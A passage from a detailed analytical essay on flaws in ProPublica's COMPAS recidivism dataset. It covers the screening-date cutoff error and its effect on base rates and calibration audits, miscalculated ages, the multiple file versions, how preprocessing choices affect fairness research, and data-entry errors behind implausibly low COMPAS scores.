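Part of this is arithmetic, since inflating the number of recidivists by the same factor in two groups pushes the ratio of their base rates towards 1. But the rule inflated the number of white recidivists by 50 percent and of black recidivists by 41 percent, because a larger share of the white recidivists had late screening dates. If the rule had inflated both groups by the same factor, correcting it would have widened the gap in predictive value from 3.8 points to only about 4.0. Nearly all of the increase to 6.0 therefore comes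 from the uneven inflation. An imbalance of this size would arise by chance about once in forty samples, so the 6.0 is only approximate. It is still a better estimate than 3.8, because it comes from people whom ProPublica selected without regard to whether they had a new arrest.

The corrected base rates also make more of the disparity in false positive rates look unavoidable. If COMPAS had its overall predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, the identity would imply an 18-point gap between their false positive rates. With ProPublica's base rates, the implied gap is about 16 points. The actual gap is 21.4 points. The correction therefore somewhat strengthens the argument that unequal base rates explain unequal errors, but it weakens the claim that COMPAS met its own standard of equal predictive value.

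### Calibration audits that used the file

Northpointe had every reason to look for mistakes in ProPublica's work, but it used ProPublica's files in its 2016 reply and missed this one. It therefore published predictive values that were too high, which made its own product look better than it was. Three outside critics, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also missed the error. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), they accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and set out to test COMPAS by the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. They downloaded ProPublica's data and code, kept the 5,278 black and white defendants in the smaller regression sample, and described the result as having a two-year follow-up.

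Their audit tested calibration, meaning whether a given score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in each group. If the surplus recidivists in a group have the same distribution of scores as its other recidivists, outcome-dependent sampling inflates the group's odds of rearrest by the same factor at every score. This factor is 1.41 for black defendants and 1.50 for white defendants. Dividing the published odds by these factors gives approximate corrected odds, which can be converted to rearrest rates. The calculation assumes that the surplus was the same in the regression sample as in the two-year file.

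| COMPAS category | White, as published | White, approximate correction | Black, as published | Black, approximate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 29% | 21% | 35% | 28% |
| Medium (5–7) | 53% | 43% | 56% | 47% |
| High (8–10) | 73% | 64% | 75% | 68% |

All the rates fall by 7 to 10 points. In the medium and high categories, the difference between the groups grows from 2 or 3 points to about 4.

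The error does not affect some of the tests that Flores and colleagues ran. Among black defendants, a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one 70 percent of the time. Among white defendants, the figure was 69 percent. This measure does not depend on the base rate, so extra recidivists with typical scores leave it unchanged. The same is true of the slope in their logistic regression, in which each extra decile multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.30, with no significant difference between the groups.

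The rule matters more for Flores and colleagues' test of the intercept, which compares the odds of rearrest for black and white defendants of the same age, sex and score. They found that the odds were 1.09 times as high for black defendants, a difference too small to be statistically significant, and counted this as evidence against bias. But the rule inflated the odds by a factor of about 1.50 for white defendants and 1.41 for black defendants, so the corrected ratio would be about 1.09 × 1.50 / 1.41 = 1.16, which is close to the usual threshold of significance. That ratio would mean that COMPAS slightly underestimates the risk of black defendants relative to white defendants with the same score, the reverse of the bias that ProPublica alleged.

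Chouldechova plotted the recidivism rate at each decile for black and white defendants and judged that COMPAS appeared to be well calibrated. Barenstein redrew this plot, along with several from other papers, using the corrected file. The rates are lower at every decile, but the comparison between the two groups looks broadly the same. In another redrawn chart, the decile at which recidivists start to outnumber non-recidivists moves from a little over 5 to almost 7. ProPublica's cutoff of 5 had seemed to fall near the point where a new arrest becomes more likely than not, but in the corrected data it falls well below that point.

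This error is not evidence of a mistake in COMPAS itself. Barenstein thinks Northpointe is unlikely to have made a similar error when it built the score, and therefore suggests that the finding may have limited practical importance.

### What the correction leaves unsolved

Anyone who has the screening dates can apply Barenstein's correction by deleting the rows with later dates. Some of the unequal treatment of recidivists and non-recidivists remains, because ProPublica kept non-recidivists only if they had spent two full years outside jail and prison. A non-recidivist who was screened in February 2014 and then served four months is therefore missing from the file, while a person with the same screening date and sentence who was later rearrested is included.

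ProPublica lost more non-recidivists in this way as the screening date approached the cutoff. Among non-recidivists screened before mid-January 2014, 88 to 92 percent had two years of observed freedom. By 1 April the share had dropped to about 71 percent. Barenstein concluded that the best cutoff would be in early January, which would keep most of the data and avoid the steep decline. The choice hardly affects the base rate, which is 36.3 percent with a cutoff of 15 January and 36.2 percent with the simpler one.

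An earlier cutoff still leaves out the 8 to 12 percent of non-recidivists who spent longer in custody. If a tenth of the non-recidivists before April 2014 are missing for this reason, they number about 420, and restoring them would lower the base rate to about 34 percent, the figure that the survival curve gives for the full data. (That would slightly overcorrect, since some of them had less than two years in which to be rearrested.)

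Their absence could also affect the false positive rate, which the main correction does not change. People who serve long sentences may well have higher scores than other non-recidivists. If COMPAS had flagged 60 percent of the missing 420, the overall false positive rate would be 35 percent instead of 32. Barenstein did not break down the missing people by race, so it is unclear whether their absence widens or narrows the gap between black and white defendants.

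A smaller inconsistency is that the dataset counts as recidivists some people who committed the new offence while still in custody for the old one. Strictly, a study of behaviour after release should exclude them. Barenstein estimated that they make up less than 2 percent of recidivists and that removing them would lower the base rate by less than a percentage point.

Survival analysis needs no cutoff and uses all 10,331 people. But it estimates the rate at which a group reoffends over time, and does not classify a particular person with nineteen months of follow-up as a recidivist or non-recidivist. An audit built on a four-cell table requires that classification for everyone, so dropping the late screenings remains the practical choice. Barenstein left some smaller defects in ProPublica's files uncorrected to keep the two versions comparable.

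### Models trained on the two-year file

COMPAS existed before ProPublica compiled its data, so the surplus recidivists could not influence its scores. But a model that is trained on the two-year file and fits it well overstates everyone's odds of rearrest by a factor of about 1.44, the ratio of 3,251 to 2,253. It predicts about 38 percent for someone whose true probability of rearrest is 30 percent, and 59 percent when the true probability is 50 percent.

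A calibration test on held-out rows from the same file will not reveal this, because those rows contain the same surplus. The model's predictions will match the recorded outcomes but still be too high for the defendants the file is supposed to represent.

The inflation also changes the error rates of models trained on this file, though it did not change those of COMPAS. Many classifiers flag a person when the predicted probability exceeds 50 percent, which for these models corresponds to a true probability of only 41 percent. They therefore flag more people than models trained on the corrected file would, with more false positives and fewer false negatives. ProPublica's sampling rule has in effect shifted the cutoff at which researchers compare false positive rates by race.

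The cutoff error also lets a model predict the outcome from the screening date or anything close to it, such as the date of arrest or of entry to jail. Fabris and colleagues list the defect as data leakage, meaning that the predictors contain information about the outcome that nobody would have in real use. In the two-year file, a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone screened after 1 April 2014 and for no one else is right for 4,961 of the 7,214 defendants, or 69 percent, without using any other information about them. COMPAS is right for 65 percent. Splitting the file at random into training and test data leaves the leak in both parts. Splitting it by date creates a different problem, because a test set taken from the last nine months would contain only recidivists.

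Fabris and colleagues conclude that researchers need to prepare the data more thoroughly than ProPublica did, and warn that the lack of a standard procedure makes results hard to reproduce and compare. If one team keeps the late screenings and another removes them, the first has a base rate of 45 percent and the second 36 percent, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable even if their methods are identical.

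The uncorrected data also spread through copies. One copy, *compas-two-years*, went online on OpenML, a public site for machine-learning datasets, in November 2019, five months after Barenstein's paper first appeared. It has 14 columns, and the prediction target is the two-year recidivism label. Its description credits ProPublica's repository and states that the data were reduced to relevant features, but does not mention the cutoff. Dropping the date columns from a copy removes the most obvious leak, but the surplus recidivists remain, and users no longer have the dates they would need to find them.

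## Missing, repeated and dropped records, and the several versions of the file

Besides the date cutoff, ProPublica's sample has several smaller faults, which Barenstein listed. Most come from the list of 11,757 people scored before trial, which ProPublica used to make its other files.

| Defect | People | Share of 11,757 | How ProPublica handled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching criminal case | 719 | 6.1% | Coded the outcome as −1 and left them out of the two-year file |
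| Identification numbers 11002 to 11757 | 756 | 6.4% | Left them out, without explanation |
| More than one screening date | 688 | 5.9% | Kept one date per person |
| Negative time at liberty | 63 | 0.5% | Added the negative amounts to the person's total |

### People who are missing or appear twice

The 719 people with no matching case had taken the COMPAS assessment after an arrest, so a case should exist somewhere. ProPublica gave them −1 in the outcome column, where everyone else has 0 or 1. Averaging that column over the full list without removing them gives a base rate that is too low.

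Their absence from the other files has a limited effect on the base rate. Of the 10,331 people who remain after both removals, 33.6 percent had a new arrest before April 2016. Another 670 people are missing only because they had no case. Including them would put the rate between 31.6 percent, if none had been arrested again, and 37.7 percent, if all had. Neither extreme is likely. Barenstein did not divide the 719 by race, so their effect on the gap between black and white defendants is unknown.

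The absence of the 756 people with the highest identification numbers is harder to explain. The numbers do not follow the order of the screening dates, and many of these people took the assessment before April 2014 and had the two years of follow-up that ProPublica wanted. About 70 percent of the other defendants reached the two-year file, which suggests that this deletion removed roughly 490 people from it. If the numbering is unrelated to the people's characteristics, the loss only widens the margins of error by about 3 percent. Restoring these people takes some work because the full list has neither a two-year outcome nor the prison dates needed to calculate one.

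Repeated screenings could affect the data out of proportion to their number. Pretrial Services interviewed people after an arrest, so a second screening date usually means a second arrest. If ProPublica kept the first date, the second arrest counts as a new offence and the person is recorded as a recidivist. If it kept the second, the first arrest becomes part of the person's criminal history, and the person may be recorded as a non-recidivist. Barenstein did not examine how ProPublica chose, and judged the group too small to affect the finding about the cutoff. That seems right for the cutoff but is less certain for the base rate, since 688 is a fifth of the number of people with a new arrest in the full data.

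Time at liberty cannot be negative, so the negative values must come from wrong or misordered dates. ProPublica included these values when it added up each person's time outside custody, which lowered the totals for the people affected. Non-recidivists needed two full years outside custody to enter the two-year file, so at most a few dozen of them are missing for this reason.

During the unexplained fall in screenings in June and July 2013, people waited an average of 3.3 days between entering jail and taking the assessment, compared with 0.6 days in the rest of the data. Pretrial Services may have fallen behind with its interviews, in which case people who left jail within a day or two would have gone without a score. Any effect on the outcomes seems to have been small. Barenstein found no other difference between these people and the rest, and the recorded recidivism rate was between 35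 and 36 percent in both affected quarters and the two that followed.

The files do not show who died or moved out of Florida after the screening. These people count as non-recidivists even though Broward County had less than two years in which to arrest them.

### Ages calculated in 2016

ProPublica calculated each person's age as of early April 2016, when it collected the data. A study of recidivism needs the age at screening, when the two-year period begins. Barenstein noticed this and wrote that some people may be up to two years younger than the file indicates.

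The dates imply a larger error. The first screenings were in January 2013, 39 months before ProPublica collected the data, and the last were in December 2014, 15 months before. Recorded ages are therefore between one and a quarter and three and a quarter years too high, and at least two years too high for everyone screened on or before 1 April 2014.

This matters most where researchers use ProPublica's three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A hypothetical man born in June 1990 and assessed in February 2013 would have been 22 at the time, but the file would list his age as 25, which puts him in the middle band. These errors always overstate age, so the youngest band loses members and the oldest gains them.

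We can roughly estimate how many people are in the wrong age band from the age distribution that Fabris and colleagues published for the two-year file. People with recorded ages from 20 to 29 make up 42.4 percent of the file, or about 306 people for each year of age. If screenings were spread evenly over time, the average error is about two and a half years, so about 750 people in the middle band were under 25 at screening. By the same calculation for people in their forties, about 260 people in the oldest band belong in the middle one. The total is about 1,000 people, or one in seven.

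The age error also interacts with the cutoff error. A woman who was 22 and a half when screened in July 2013 has a recorded age of 25, but a woman who was the same age when screened in July 2014 has a recorded age of 24 and stays in the youngest band. Because the surplus recidivists were screened later, the youngest band has kept a larger share of them than of the other defendants who were the same age at screening.

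The age error does not change the error rates by race, because the four-cell table does not use age and COMPAS had the correct age when it calculated the scores. It does affect regressions that adjust for age and models that use age as a predictor. It also affects the two largest racial groups differently. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, recalculated the ages and found a median age at screening of 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. A larger share of black defendants is therefore close to the boundary at 25, where most of the people placed in the wrong age group are.

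The birth dates seem mostly sound. When Rudin and colleagues plotted raw COMPAS scores against the recalculated ages at screening, the lowest scores at each age formed a smooth curve. Fewer than ten people fell clearly below it, where a person with a wrong birth date might appear. The error in ProPublica's ages comes from the date it counted from. Below the age of about 33, the curve falls by 0.056 points a year, so anyone who tries to work out the COMPAS formula from those ages is off by 0.07 to 0.18 points for a typical young defendant.

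### Six sets of records and two outcome columns

"The COMPAS data" can refer to any of at least six sets of records.

| Records | Who is included | What ProPublica used it for |
|---|---|---|
| 11,757 | Everyone scored before trial | Starting list |
| 10,331 | The same people, without those with no case or a high identification number | Survival models |
| 7,214 | The two-year file | Error rates by race |
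| 6,172 | The two-year file after further filters | Regressions |
| 6,454 | The two-year data on violent offences | Error rates for the violence score |
| 4,743 | A smaller file on violent offences | Some other parts of the violence analysis |

ProPublica's published code produces the set of 6,172 people by applying four conditions to the two-year file, which Fabris and colleagues list. The arrest or charge date must be within 30 days of the screening, the outcome must be known, the charge must be a felony or a misdemeanour, and the person must have a valid score. The outcome and score conditions should remove nobody, since ProPublica had already excluded people with an outcome of −1 or no valid score category. The date and charge conditions therefore account for the loss of 1,042 people, or 14 percent of the file.

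The 30-day rule makes sense for ProPublica's regression, which uses the degree of the charge. If the nearest charge is months away from the screening, ProPublica has probably linked the score to the wrong case, and the degree would be wrong. An audit of error rates does not use the charge, so there is less reason to exclude these people. Many researchers apply the filters anyway because they come with ProPublica's code.

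The two-year file has two outcome columns, `two_year_recid` and `is_recid`, and the choice between them is easy to overlook. They disagree for the 220 people whose new arrest came more than two years after screening: `two_year_recid` marks them as non-recidivists and `is_recid` marks them as recidivists. The datasheet by Fabris and colleagues describes `is_recid` as covering offences within two years, which is wrong for these 220 people. It also gives the meaning of `two_year_recid`, the column behind ProPublica's tables, as "Unknown".

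With two outcome columns and the choice of whether to remove the late screenings, a researcher can get four different base rates from the same download:

| | Late screenings kept | Late screenings removed |
|---|---|---|
| `two_year_recid` | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| `is_recid` | 48.1% | 39.8% |

Using `is_recid` would also lower the overall false positive rate in the two-year file from 32.3 to about 30.5 percent and raise the positive predictive value from 61 to about 66 percent, if COMPAS flagged the 220 people as often as it flagged other recidivists. The two-year column is the better choice because `is_recid` counts arrests over more than three years for people screened in January 2013 but over only two years for people screened in March 2014.

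Some columns have exact copies, including the decile score, the number of prior offences and the screening date. Someone who removes the decile score before training a new model, so that the model cannot copy COMPAS, may leave the duplicate in.

The violent-offence files have a more serious problem. Barenstein found that the smaller file, with 4,743 people, leaves out non-violent recidivists. An audit of the COMPAS violence score should count these people, such as someone arrested again for shoplifting, among those who did not go on to commit a violent offence.

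Suppose that among 1,000 defendants, 100 are charged with a new violent offence, 300 with a non-violent one and 600 with nothing. The base rate for violence is 10 percent, but it rises to 14 percent if the 300 non-violent recidivists are dropped. Suppose also that the violence score flags half of the non-violent recidivists and a quarter of the people with no new charge. The correct false positive rate is then 33 percent (300 of 900), but the reduced file gives 25 percent (150 of 600). Dropping these records lowers the false positive rate more in a group with more non-violent recidivists. If black defendants have a higher rate of non-violent recidivism than white defendants, as they do for recidivism overall, the reduced file probably understates the gap in false positive rates between the two groups.

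ProPublica's main results on violence came from the set of 6,454 people, not from the published violence file. Anyone who uses the published file to reproduce ProPublica's table of errors for violent recidivism will therefore get different numbers. The set of 6,454 correctly keeps the non-violent recidivists, but it also keeps people with no matching case, whom ProPublica had excluded from the general two-year file. ProPublica did not make this set readily available, though others can reconstruct it.

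### Rebuilding the data from the raw records

ProPublica published its raw data and analysis code, but not the code that turned charges, arrests and jail stays into one row per person. So Rudin and colleagues wrote their own. Their appendix lists the decisions they had to make, many of which differ from ProPublica's.

Rudin and colleagues started from the same 11,757 people but calculated a separate set of variables for each screening date, so a person with two screenings can appear twice. When someone had several scores from the same day, only an identification number distinguished them, and Rudin and colleagues used the score with the larger identification number. To find the offence that led to a screening, they used the most recent charge on or before the screening date and treated the offence as missing if no charge fell within 30 days. ProPublica's window also extends to 30 days after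 the screening. Rudin and colleagues calculated age at screening, and they counted any new charge within two years as recidivism, whereas ProPublica also required a jail booking.

For analyses that needed the outcome, they used only people with two years of later data, which avoided the cutoff error. An early version of their paper appeared in 2018, the year before Barenstein reported the error, but as Barenstein remarks, they did not mention how their data differed from ProPublica's.

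Rudin and colleagues then repeated ProPublica's regression, and some of the coefficients changed considerably.

| Factor | ProPublica (6,172 records) | Rudin and colleagues (5,759 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 0.477 | 0.521 |
| Under 25, compared with 25 to 45 | 1.308 | 1.445 |
| Over 45, compared with 25 to 45 | −1.356 | −1.489 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.155 |
| Female | 0.221 | 0.124 |
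| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.311 | −0.464 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 | 0.492 |

The coefficient for race in this regression is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds of a medium or high score were 1.61 times as high for black defendants as for comparable white defendants in ProPublica's data, and 1.68 times as high in the rebuilt data. ProPublica converted its coefficient into the statement that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get such a score, and the same conversion gives 51 percent for the rebuilt data. The coefficients differ by 0.044, which is less than the standard error of either (about 0.07), so the increase may not be meaningful. But the result shows that the racial difference in ProPublica's regression did not depend on the surplus recidivists or the wrong ages.

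Both age coefficients are further from zero in the rebuilt data, as one would expect after correcting the age bands, because people in the wrong band make neighbouring bands look more alike. The correction should also have lowered the coefficient for race. The wrong ages put some young defendants with high scores in the middle band, and because black defendants are younger on average, the regression attributes part of the effect of youth to race. The race coefficient rose slightly instead, so something else must have pushed it up. Rudin and colleagues changed too many things at once to isolate the cause.

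The coefficient for prior offences is more than 40 percent smaller in the rebuilt data than in ProPublica's. Each prior offence multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by 1.17, compared with 1.31 in ProPublica's data. Much of this gap may arise because the two datasets count prior offences differently. Rudin and colleagues counted charges, because the arrest records do not identify which law the person was accused of breaking, and one arrest often leads to several charges. If ProPublica's count has fewer entries per arrest, each entry will have a larger effect. Anyone who cites either figure as the weight COMPAS gives to criminal history should therefore say what the count includes.

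Rudin and colleagues do not accept the race coefficient as evidence of bias, even in their own version. They argue that three broad age bands poorly match how COMPAS uses age, and that the significance tests are therefore invalid. Cleaner data would not answer this objection, because it concerns the form of the regression.

### How much preprocessing changes fairness results

Researchers who download the data have to make most of these choices themselves or accept ProPublica's. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, studied how researchers handled such choices in 280 experiments from 142 papers, on 36 datasets. COMPAS appeared in 69 of the papers. Ten of these lacked enough information to show how they had handled race. The other 59 handled it in eight ways, mostly by dropping or merging the smaller groups. This count understates the variety, because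 the papers also used different versions of the file.

The survey found similar gaps in the documentation of other datasets. Of the 262 experiments that predicted an outcome, 41 did not give enough information to identify it. Half left the choice of predictors unclear. Only 39 percent of all 280 experiments came with code. When a COMPAS experiment does not describe its outcome, a reader cannot tell which of the four base rates above applies.

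To test whether such choices affect the results, Simson and colleagues ran an experiment on another popular dataset, about telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank. Nine papers had used it in seven different ways. The papers differed in which version of the file they used, which characteristic they protected from discrimination (age, occupation or marital status) and how they divided people into groups. Simson and colleagues recreated all seven setups and trained 13 standard models in each, averaging the results over ten random divisions into training and test data. They then ranked the models twice, once by predictive performance and once by the difference in error rates between groups.

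The models' performance rankings were similar across the seven setups, with an average correlation of 0.747 (1 would mean identical rankings). For fairness, the average correlation was 0.04, so a model's rank in one setup was almost no use for predicting its rank in another. The second-fairest model in one setup was the second-least fair in another. Simson and colleagues repeated the test with the specialised fairness algorithms that Friedler and co-authors had compared in 2019, and the fairness rankings were again unstable.

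This is strong evidence that papers on "the same" dataset may not be comparable, but 0.04 probably overstates the problem for COMPAS. Some of the seven setups protect different characteristics, and the model that is fairest by age need not be the fairest by marital status. COMPAS studies nearly always compare racial groups. The gap between the best and worst models also averaged 0.10 in fairness, compared with 0.20 in performance, and small random differences can reorder models that are nearly tied.

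Preprocessing choices have less effect on audits of COMPAS's own scores, because the scores stay the same whichever records a researcher keeps, and the error rates by race are similar in the sets of 7,214 and 6,172 records. These choices are a greater concern in studies that train several models on the data and recommend one because it is a few points fairer than the others.

Empty cells also cause differences. According to Fabris and colleagues, every row of the 6,172-record version has at least one, partly because one column is entirely blank. A program that deletes all incomplete rows would therefore delete the whole dataset unless the user had first removed some columns. Many of the other gaps are meaningful. For example, the date of a new offence is blank for people who have none on record. Deleting the rows where it is blank would leave only recidivists, and software that fills in gaps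 automatically would add offence dates for people with no new offence on record.

Software packages hide some of these decisions from their users. The documentation of the Responsibly package uses the filtered set of 6,172 records. AI Fairness 360, a widely used collection of fairness measures and methods, supplies an already processed version of COMPAS. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) uses this version so that others can reproduce the work. The paper mentions that the package deletes rows with missing values and turns categories into yes-or-no columns, but it does not give the number of records that remain.

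Their paper is a useful test of how much the version matters, because its main result is a formula. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. Elzayn and Goldin measure how far such a score departs from each of the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues: calibration within groups, balance for recidivists and balance for non-recidivists. They weight each departure by how many people from both groups it involves, and prove that the total unfairness equals

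**mean squared error × (black share of recidivists − black share of non-recidivists).**

Across four kinds of model trained on COMPAS and three other datasets, the totals closely followed the formula. Methods designed to make models fairer mostly reduced one form of unfairness while increasing another.

The formula is a mathematical identity, so it holds despite errors in the data, but its second factor depends on which records are in the file. Among black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file, 66.3 percent of recidivists and 54.7 percent of non-recidivists are black, a difference of 11.6 points. Removing the late screenings raises the share among recidivists to 67.6 percent and the difference to 12.9 points. For a model with the same mean squared error, the total amount of unfairness is therefore 11 percent larger in the corrected file.

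## Low scores for people with long criminal records

The defects described so far arose after COMPAS had scored the defendants, when ProPublica compiled its files or other people copied them. But a typing error on the COMPAS form changes the score itself. The judge sees the wrong score, and rebuilding the dataset from court records can't correct it.

### From the form to the score

For COMPAS in general, Blomberg and colleagues estimate that about a third of the information comes from official records, a third from self-report questions and a third from a scripted interview. The software groups the entries into subscales and combines these with the person's age and age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues reproduce the formula for the violence score from Northpointe's 2019 guide. Each w is a weight, which may differ from term to term:

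raw violence score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

The weights are still secret, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a study of a New Mexico jail. Northpointe does publish which items belong to each subscale, and Rudin and colleagues list the items.

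| Subscale | Items | Score it feeds | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Involvement | 4 | General | Total arrests, jail sentences of 30 days or more |
| History of Violence | 9 | Violence | Earlier arrests for felony assault, murder or weapons offences |
| History of Noncompliance | 5 | Violence | Probation violations, new arrests while on probation |
| Vocation/Education | 12 | Both | Current job, school grades |
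| Substance Abuse | 10 | General | Past treatment for alcohol or drugs |

Accounts of the general score's inputs differ. *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) lists criminal associates and juvenile delinquency among the main ones, along with criminal history and drug involvement. For the violence score, it lists the same five inputs as the formula.

Staff can make a typing error whenever they copy a criminal record or an answer onto the form. If a man has three earlier arrests for felony assault and the clerk enters 0, his History of Violence subscale falls, and so does his violence score. His general score does not change, because it uses his total number of arrests, which is entered separately. A clerk who searches for a misspelled name may find no record and enter zeros throughout.

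Most counts on the form stop at "3 or more" or "5 or more", so entering 7 instead of 6 has no effect. But total arrests has no upper limit, so entering 2 instead of 22 could have a large effect. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* lists a Lie Scale and a test for random responding, but these check the defendant's answers and would not catch a mistyped number of arrests.

### How many forms would contain an error

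Rudin and colleagues illustrate the risk with a form of more than 100 questions. Even a 1 percent error rate, they write, could cause multiple wrong entries on almost every person's questionnaire. That overstates it. If errors are independent, the share of forms with no error is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each item, which gives these results:

| Items on the form | Average number of errors | Forms with at least one error | Forms with two or more |
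|---|---|---|---|
| 137 (full questionnaire) | 1.4 | 75% | 40% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 63% | 26% |
| 26 (items behind the violence score) | 0.3 | 23% | 3% |

At a 1 percent error rate, most full questionnaires would contain an error, but only a minority would contain two or more. For 95 percent of forms to have two or more, the error rate would have to be about 3.5 percent with 137 questions and nearly 5 percent with 100. The last row matters most because mistakes in items that the score does not use cannot change it. The 1 percent rate is only an illustration, and Rudin and colleagues had no completed forms from which to measure the real rate.

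Data entry errors can also affect tools with shorter forms. Rudin and colleagues cite a California case in which someone mistyped part of a defendant's criminal history into a much simpler scoring tool. The defendant was released and allegedly killed a bystander before the trial.

### The case of Glenn Rodríguez

The best-documented error on a COMPAS form comes from a New York prison. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described it in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Glenn Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison for taking part at 16 in a robbery in which a man died, and he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct among its concerns.

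New York's version of the form measures misconduct using the prisoner's official record of infractions and question 19, where an evaluator judges whether the prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez.

Rodríguez could not see how the software weighted the answer, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man matched him on everything except question 19. Another had a "yes" changed to "no" in a reassessment, and his score dropped from 8 to 1. Rodríguez complained, and in September 2016 a prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change. Nobody issued a new score, so he went before the board again in January 2017 with the old one. This time the board granted him parole. Wexler's New York Times article *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he left prison in mid-May and argues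 that he might have gone home much earlier if he could have examined the scoring.

The disputed entry was an evaluator's opinion of his behaviour in prison, so Rudin and colleagues are not quite right to cite this as a case of incorrect criminal history data. The entry raised a misconduct score, which the Broward audits do not use. The case is good evidence that a single yes-or-no answer can move a COMPAS score across most of its range, but weaker evidence about recidivism scores, which use other items and may weight them more evenly.

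### Seventeen low scores in Broward

In the Broward data, Rudin and colleagues looked for people whose violence scores seemed too low for their criminal histories. They published a table of 17 people with decile scores from 1 to 4. Six had a score of 1, the lowest possible. These six had 2 to 22 earlier arrests and 4 to 40 earlier charges. The person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had an armed robbery on record, along with several charges of violence against police officers. Another of the six had a charge of attempted murder, and a third had 11 counts of armed robbery.

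Rudin and colleagues argue that good answers elsewhere on the form, such as a steady job or a high-school diploma, could not have offset these records. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest have negative weights, so a favourable answer about work can keep points from being added but cannot cancel points that come from a criminal record. Age can lower a score, but Rudin and colleagues found that its effect changes little from year to year among older people. They conclude that it should be impossible for a person with a long violent record to get a very low violence score unless someone entered the inputs wrongly or left them out.

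The argument about jobs and diplomas is sound if the documentation is right. The argument about age is weaker. Rudin and colleagues used the lowest raw scores at each age to estimate the violence score of a person with no other risk factors. Their curve falls from −2.9 at age 25 to −4.3 at age 55, where it is nearly flat. A 55-year-old's record could therefore add 1.4 points before the raw score reached that of a 25-year-old with a clean record. The lowest decile covers a range of raw scores, so an older person whose record adds points can still get a 1. The table does not give the ages of the 17 people, and none of them scored below the curve.

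Rudin and colleagues also found that the violence score depends only weakly on criminal history. If they are right, some people with long records will have low scores even when every entry is correct. But if staff often mistyped criminal histories, the score would appear to depend on them less than it really does.

### Northpointe's reply

*Setting the Record Straight* (2020), by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe, responds to the paper. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes several of their objections and replies to them.

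Jackson and Mendoza objected to the description of COMPAS as a tool based on 137 variables. Rudin and colleagues conceded that the violence score uses at most 26 of them, the total for its three subscales, not counting the two ages. equivant had stated in 2018 that the risk assessment has only six inputs, and Severson gives five for the violence score. Severson counts each subscale as one input, however many questions it contains, and equivant probably does too. The relevant count for data entry errors is the number of questions, because a clerk can mistype the answer to any of them.

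They also said that the formula in Northpointe's guide was an informal description for practitioners, which left out how the company transforms variables such as age. Rudin and colleagues replied that it was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters might well read it as one. This exchange weakens both sides, because Northpointe published a formula that it did not want readers to take literally, and the argument that the low scores are impossible relies on the same guide. It would still be strange if a transformation made an arrest for armed robbery lower someone's score.

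Another objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They repeated part of the analysis for the general score, treating all charges with the same date as one arrest, and the link between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer. Some of the apparent mismatch had therefore come from their counting method. But the objection does not explain the low scores in the 17 cases, because the table lists arrests as well as charges, and 22 arrests is a long record.

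Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answered that the person being scored does not have this access. Errors might be easier to find in a newer version, COMPAS-R, which equivant describes as having fewer items and a transparent scoring method that adds up points.

### Other explanations for the low scores

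Information missing from the public files cannot easily explain why people with long criminal records received scores as low as 1. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers about work, education or substance abuse, but according to the documentation those answers can only raise a score. They could explain a surprisingly high score, such as a 9 for a person with a short record.

Differences in what counts as criminal history better explain some of the 17. COMPAS does not count the charge that led to the assessment. Rudin and colleagues left that charge out of their totals of arrests and charges, but according to a note to their table, the selected offences listed beside each person may include it. An attempted murder in the table could therefore be the current charge, which COMPAS should not count. The total number of arrests is not an input to the violence score either. Twenty arrests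 for shoplifting would not raise the score through the History of Violence subscale, but they could raise it in other ways, for instance if some occurred on probation.

A false match could also make a correct score look too low, by attaching a stranger's criminal history to someone with a clean record. At the 3.75 percent error rate ProPublica found in its check, there would be about 440 matching errors among the 11,757 people scored before trial. Probably only a small share of these are false matches, but Rudin and colleagues were looking for extreme cases, and a few dozen false matches could account for many of them.

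ProPublica's article contrasted a white man who scored 1 with a black man who scored 6, and listed three drunk-driving offences and a battery for the white man. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues report that they searched the county clerk's records and found only two cases with drunk-driving charges against him, both from the same day and possibly from one arrest. The mistake may therefore have been in his listed criminal history rather than in his score.

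Staff overrides are less likely to be the cause. Severson found that staff at the New Mexico jail overrode the COMPAS recommendation in about 4.8 percent of cases, for reasons such as threats against staff or a developmental disability. These overrides changed the person's security level in the jail, which is decided separately from the score. Rudin and colleagues mention that scores in Broward may have been manually overridden, but offer no evidence that any were.

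Data-entry errors could still plausibly explain some of the 17 cases, especially those with many arrests and several kinds of violent charge. But the table cannot show how common such errors are, because Rudin and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases.

### How wrong scores change the rates

Whether a wrong score is a defect in the data depends on the purpose of the audit. An audit of how Broward treated its defendants should use the scores that judges received, even the wrong ones, but an audit of the COMPAS formula needs the scores that correct entries would have produced.

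For the second kind of audit, suppose that errors wrongly flag a share a of the people who should have scored low, and give low scores to a share b of those who should have been flagged. If these shares do not depend on race or outcome, then

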